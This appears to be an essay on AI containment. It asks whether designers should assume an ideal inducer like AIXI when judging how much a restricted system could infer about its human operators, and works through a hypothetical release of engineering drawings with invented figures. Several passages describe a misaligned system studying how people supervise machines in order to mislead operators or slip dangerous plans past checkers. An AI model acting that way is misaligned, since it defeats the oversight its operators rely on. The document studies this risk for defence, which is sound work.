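A network with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each takes 112 billion bits to write down. This overstates its description length, since many slightly different weights would work equally well. The area under the training curve gives a better estimate. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves, for a version of this method, that the area is an upper bound on the description length of the weights when the code for the weights is based on what the training algorithm tends to produce. As a hypothetical example, if a network's loss during training averaged 0.05 bits per token above its final level over 200 billion tokens, the estimate would be 10 billion bits.

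Most of those bits came from the training data, which an ideal inducer could also have. Genewein and colleagues point out that the fair comparison for a trained model is AIXI given the same training data. Anyone with the data, the training code and the random seed could rerun the training, so the rival's program is then the code and the seed instead of the weights. A megabyte of code is 8 million bits, so the allowance is still millions of bits.

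A sharper limit comes from Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They let the inducer consult a body of background information, q, and prove that a rival with code p can lead it on data x by at most

I_q(p : x) + a small constant

where I_q(p : x) is the number of bits that access to p would save an inducer that already has q. Long programs don't count against the ideal unless they contain information about the data. A routine for multiplying matrices helps very little in predicting what people do, whatever its length.

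Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that programs can't create such information. On average, a 1,000-bit program that generates predictors can't give them more information about the data than the program already contained, which is at most about 1,000 bits. If a restricted system has more information about people than an ideal inducer could learn from the same training data, the system's makers supplied the extra information.

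### Traces of people in a system's design

Such a surplus could come from a language model's vocabulary, the list of tokens it can read and write. Suppose the developers of a restricted system reuse an ordinary vocabulary of 100,000 entries. At six characters per entry, the list takes about 5 million bits. An untrained network that assigns every entry the same probability has a loss of 16.6 bits on the entry for "sorry" with the space before it. A predictor that spelled out the same six characters from 27 equally likely symbols would have a loss of 28.5 bits. The network therefore starts 12 bits ahead on that word, and has a similar advantage on thousands of others. If the system could read its own files, it would also find a list of the words that people use most.

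Starting from weights already trained on web text would leave far larger traces. Smaller ones come from settings that developers chose because they had worked well on human language. The transformer may be such a trace. Ebtekar and colleagues leave open how much of its design is a historical accident and how much follows from the task of predicting language. They suggest that even Plato might have discovered it with infinite computation.

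We can repair the bound by giving the ideal inducer everything that went into the real system. Ebtekar and colleagues call this total an information vantage point, and they measure how accessible a piece of information is by the length of the shortest pointer to it. For someone without a copy of *Hamlet*, that pointer is the full text. For someone with an internet connection it is a one-line command, and for someone who has memorised the play it is just the title. If the vantage point includes the real system's vocabulary, settings and any starting weights, the ideal inducer can fall behind that system by only a small constant.

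A designer must know everything that went into the system to use the repaired bound. The bound also covers total log loss, not the answer to any one question, and even a ten-bit lead in log loss would be enough to pick out one operator among a thousand.

### Testing the forecast

Using the ideal as a forecast requires more than using it as an upper bound. As systems become more capable, they would have to come closer to the ideal, including on questions that rarely come up in training, and do so with a feasible amount of computation.

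Ebtekar and colleagues make a reasonable case that AI systems get closer to the ideal as they become more capable. General-purpose methods have displaced specialised ones. Transformers that write out intermediate steps come closer to being able to perform any computation. In wide networks, a disproportionate share of the possible weights compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute, which resembles a preference for short programs. But Ebtekar and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether this preference extends to all short programs, and what it means for practical training methods. They propose using models such as AIXI as a baseline to anticipate what future agents can do and find risks in advance.

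Their illustration of the problem of induction shows what capability tests leave open. A function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. The most obvious rule that fits is that the function returns its input, which gives 0 for 0. Another is that it returns the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19, which gives 9 for 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and each of the 19 possible answers for 0 has an equal share of them. Similarly, two systems could get identical scores on every physics test and still disagree about people, because the physics tests didn't check all of their preferences among hypotheses. This could happen even if both systems are approaching the ideal, since, as Sterkenburg objects, any computable predictor approximates it under some choice of language.

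The forecast is even weaker for rare questions, because a system's average error can be small even when its error in a rare environment is large. Genewein and colleagues expect that abilities may be jagged, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. A system might prove theorems that no mathematician could and still be bad at noticing when an engineer is bluffing. But a question that is rare in training can become common in use. An agent whose plans need an operator's approval would face questions about that operator every day, and could learn from the answers.

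As for computation, the article *Unbounded analysis* describes how long a solution in principle can take to become practical. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfect chess by searching every legal line of play. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 47 years later, after programmers had found several new ideas. The delay could be much shorter now that AI systems do research themselves. Genewein and colleagues list, among recent results, AI runs that constructed a proof of blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

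*Unbounded analysis* also describes the opposite mistake. Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must have a person hidden inside. He was right about the person, but he also argued, wrongly, that no machine could ever play chess, because the opponent's replies are not fixed in advance. A convincing argument that a machine could never work out human psychology from technical data might be wrong in the same way.

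Deep Blue won at chess without playing perfectly. Similarly, a restricted system could become dangerously good at predicting its operators after extracting only a small part of what its data contain. So the forecast can be false in general but still be correct as a warning about a particular fact.

### Whether to assume the strongest reasoner

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* tries to separate several reasons for making worst-case assumptions. One is that an adversary may be searching for weaknesses. If people check a misaligned AI's plans for hidden dangers, the AI will look for a dangerous plan that they miss, so it doesn't help that most possible plans are harmless. Another is that methods that work in the worst case also work in milder ones. Cryptographers, for example, assume that somebody reads every message, although usually nobody does. A commenter adds that the worst case is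 often much easier to reason about than realistic cases.

These reasons are especially strong when a mistake might be irreversible. A designer who plans for an ideal inducer with the right background information won't underestimate how clever the system is. Arbital's *AIXI* describes AIXI as able, to a first approximation, to solve every ordinary problem that any civilisation could, so assuming that level of ability is about as cautious as a designer can be.

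The essay itself limits the argument from adversaries, because the optimiser used in training does not search for a network that will harm anyone. The risk therefore depends on how common dangerous networks are among those that training might produce, rather than on whether any exist. Nothing in training on physics searches for facts about people, so a designer can reasonably ask how likely a network is to pick them up. The adversarial assumption fits better after deployment, when a system with goals opposed to its operators' might search all the information it has for clues about them.

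Critics of the worst-case assumption object that it rules out nearly every design because of what a machine that cannot exist could infer. Any file made by people carries some information about people, so a rule against releasing anything an ideal inducer could learn from would ban the physics library too. Developers who concluded that restriction was hopeless might then train on everything, and the resulting system would know far more about people than one trained on imperfectly restricted data.

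A defender could fall back on counting the bits each file reveals and withholding the files that reveal the most. This rule is better, but it still measures what a file reveals by what the ideal inducer could infer from it. It can mislead because it ignores the computation needed to reach a conclusion.

### Releasing a set of engineering drawings

A hypothetical restricted system has trained on the physics library and designs pumps for water treatment works. Its developers have 50,000 drawings of existing works and are considering adding them to the training data. The drawings would improve its designs, but they also show ladders, control rooms, alarms and locks. The developers worry most about facts that would help the system mislead its operators, such as how people supervise machines and when they miss faults. The figures that follow are invented.

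Suppose the drawings contain 400 bits about supervision. An ideal inducer could already have worked out 250 of them from the library and the laws of physics, for example by deriving that evolved creatures get tired, so the drawings would add only 150. A real network could not have done those derivations, but it could gain up to 400 bits from the drawings, because they contain direct evidence, such as an alarm that repeats until somebody presses a button, which shows that attention lapses. The ideal inducer's total knowledge is therefore an upper bound on a real system's, but it can gain less from a new file than the real system would.

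Whether the network would gain those bits depends partly on how many drawings it sees. If every handrail is 1.1 metres high, the network can copy the number without representing the people who hold the rail. But a plant with one night operator might have more alarms and fewer hand-turned valves than a plant with a crew of six, so a network could predict later drawings better if it inferred the crew size from earlier ones. Suppose this inference takes 200,000 bits to represent and saves 5 bits per drawing. By the trade-off that Marty and colleagues tested, it becomes worthwhile at 40,000 drawings. The network probably wouldn't learn it from a release of 10,000 drawings, but probably would from the full set.

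| Drawings | Planning for an ideal inducer | Planning for a bounded network |
|---|---|---|
| Pump interiors and pipe joints | Release, since they add little about operators | Release |
| Ladders, handrails and doors | Withhold, since they reveal body size and strength | Release, since the network can copy fixed numbers |
| Alarms and control rooms | Withhold | Withhold, since they supply conclusions the network couldn't derive |
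| Approval notes and inspection schedules | Withhold | Withhold |

The two assumptions lead to different decisions only about the ladders, handrails and doors. Suppose that releasing those is worth 10 points, and that the harm would be 1,000 points if they taught the system enough to mislead an operator. Releasing them is then worthwhile if the chance of that harm is below 1%. A planner who assumes the ideal inducer treats the harm as close to certain and gives up the 10 points. If the real chance is 0.1%, the expected harm from release is 1 point and the expected net gain is 9.

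If the harm were 100,000 points, the chance would have to be below 0.01%. It takes about 300 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a chance is below 1%, and about 30,000 for 0.01%. Each trial would be a separately trained system, so nobody could run 30,000 of them at full size. When the stakes are that high, a careful designer may act as if the ideal inducer existed, without believing that the system is anything like it.

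### What to measure

Developers could train two small networks, one with the drawings and one without, and then train both on the same conversations between plant operators. They would record each network's log loss on every passage before training on it. If the totals were 3.00 million bits without the drawings and 2.95 million with them, the network would have gained from the drawings 50,000 bits of useful knowledge about how operators talk. Marty and colleagues keep the computation for such measurements manageable by retraining after each block of data instead of after each example. The developers would have to discard both networks afterwards, since neither would still be restricted.

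Repeating the test with larger networks and more drawings would show whether the saving grows with scale, and whether it jumps near some number of drawings, as the staffing example suggests it might. If the saving stayed near zero across a thousandfold range of sizes, that would be decent evidence for releasing the ladders, but if it doubled with each increase in size, that would be a reason to withhold them even while the saving was small.

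Another test would use invented operators. Developers could use software to redraw the same works for creatures that are a metre tall, can't hear alarms, or never leave the controls, then train a network to match each drawing to its creature. Because the developers would know the right answers, any success would set a lower limit on how much a system can infer about the operators from the drawings. Failure would be harder to interpret, since a better method might succeed. So the developers could also reward the network for correct guesses and give it ten or a hundred times as long to reason about each one. If its accuracy kept rising with more time, they should expect a more capable system to learn still more from the same drawings.
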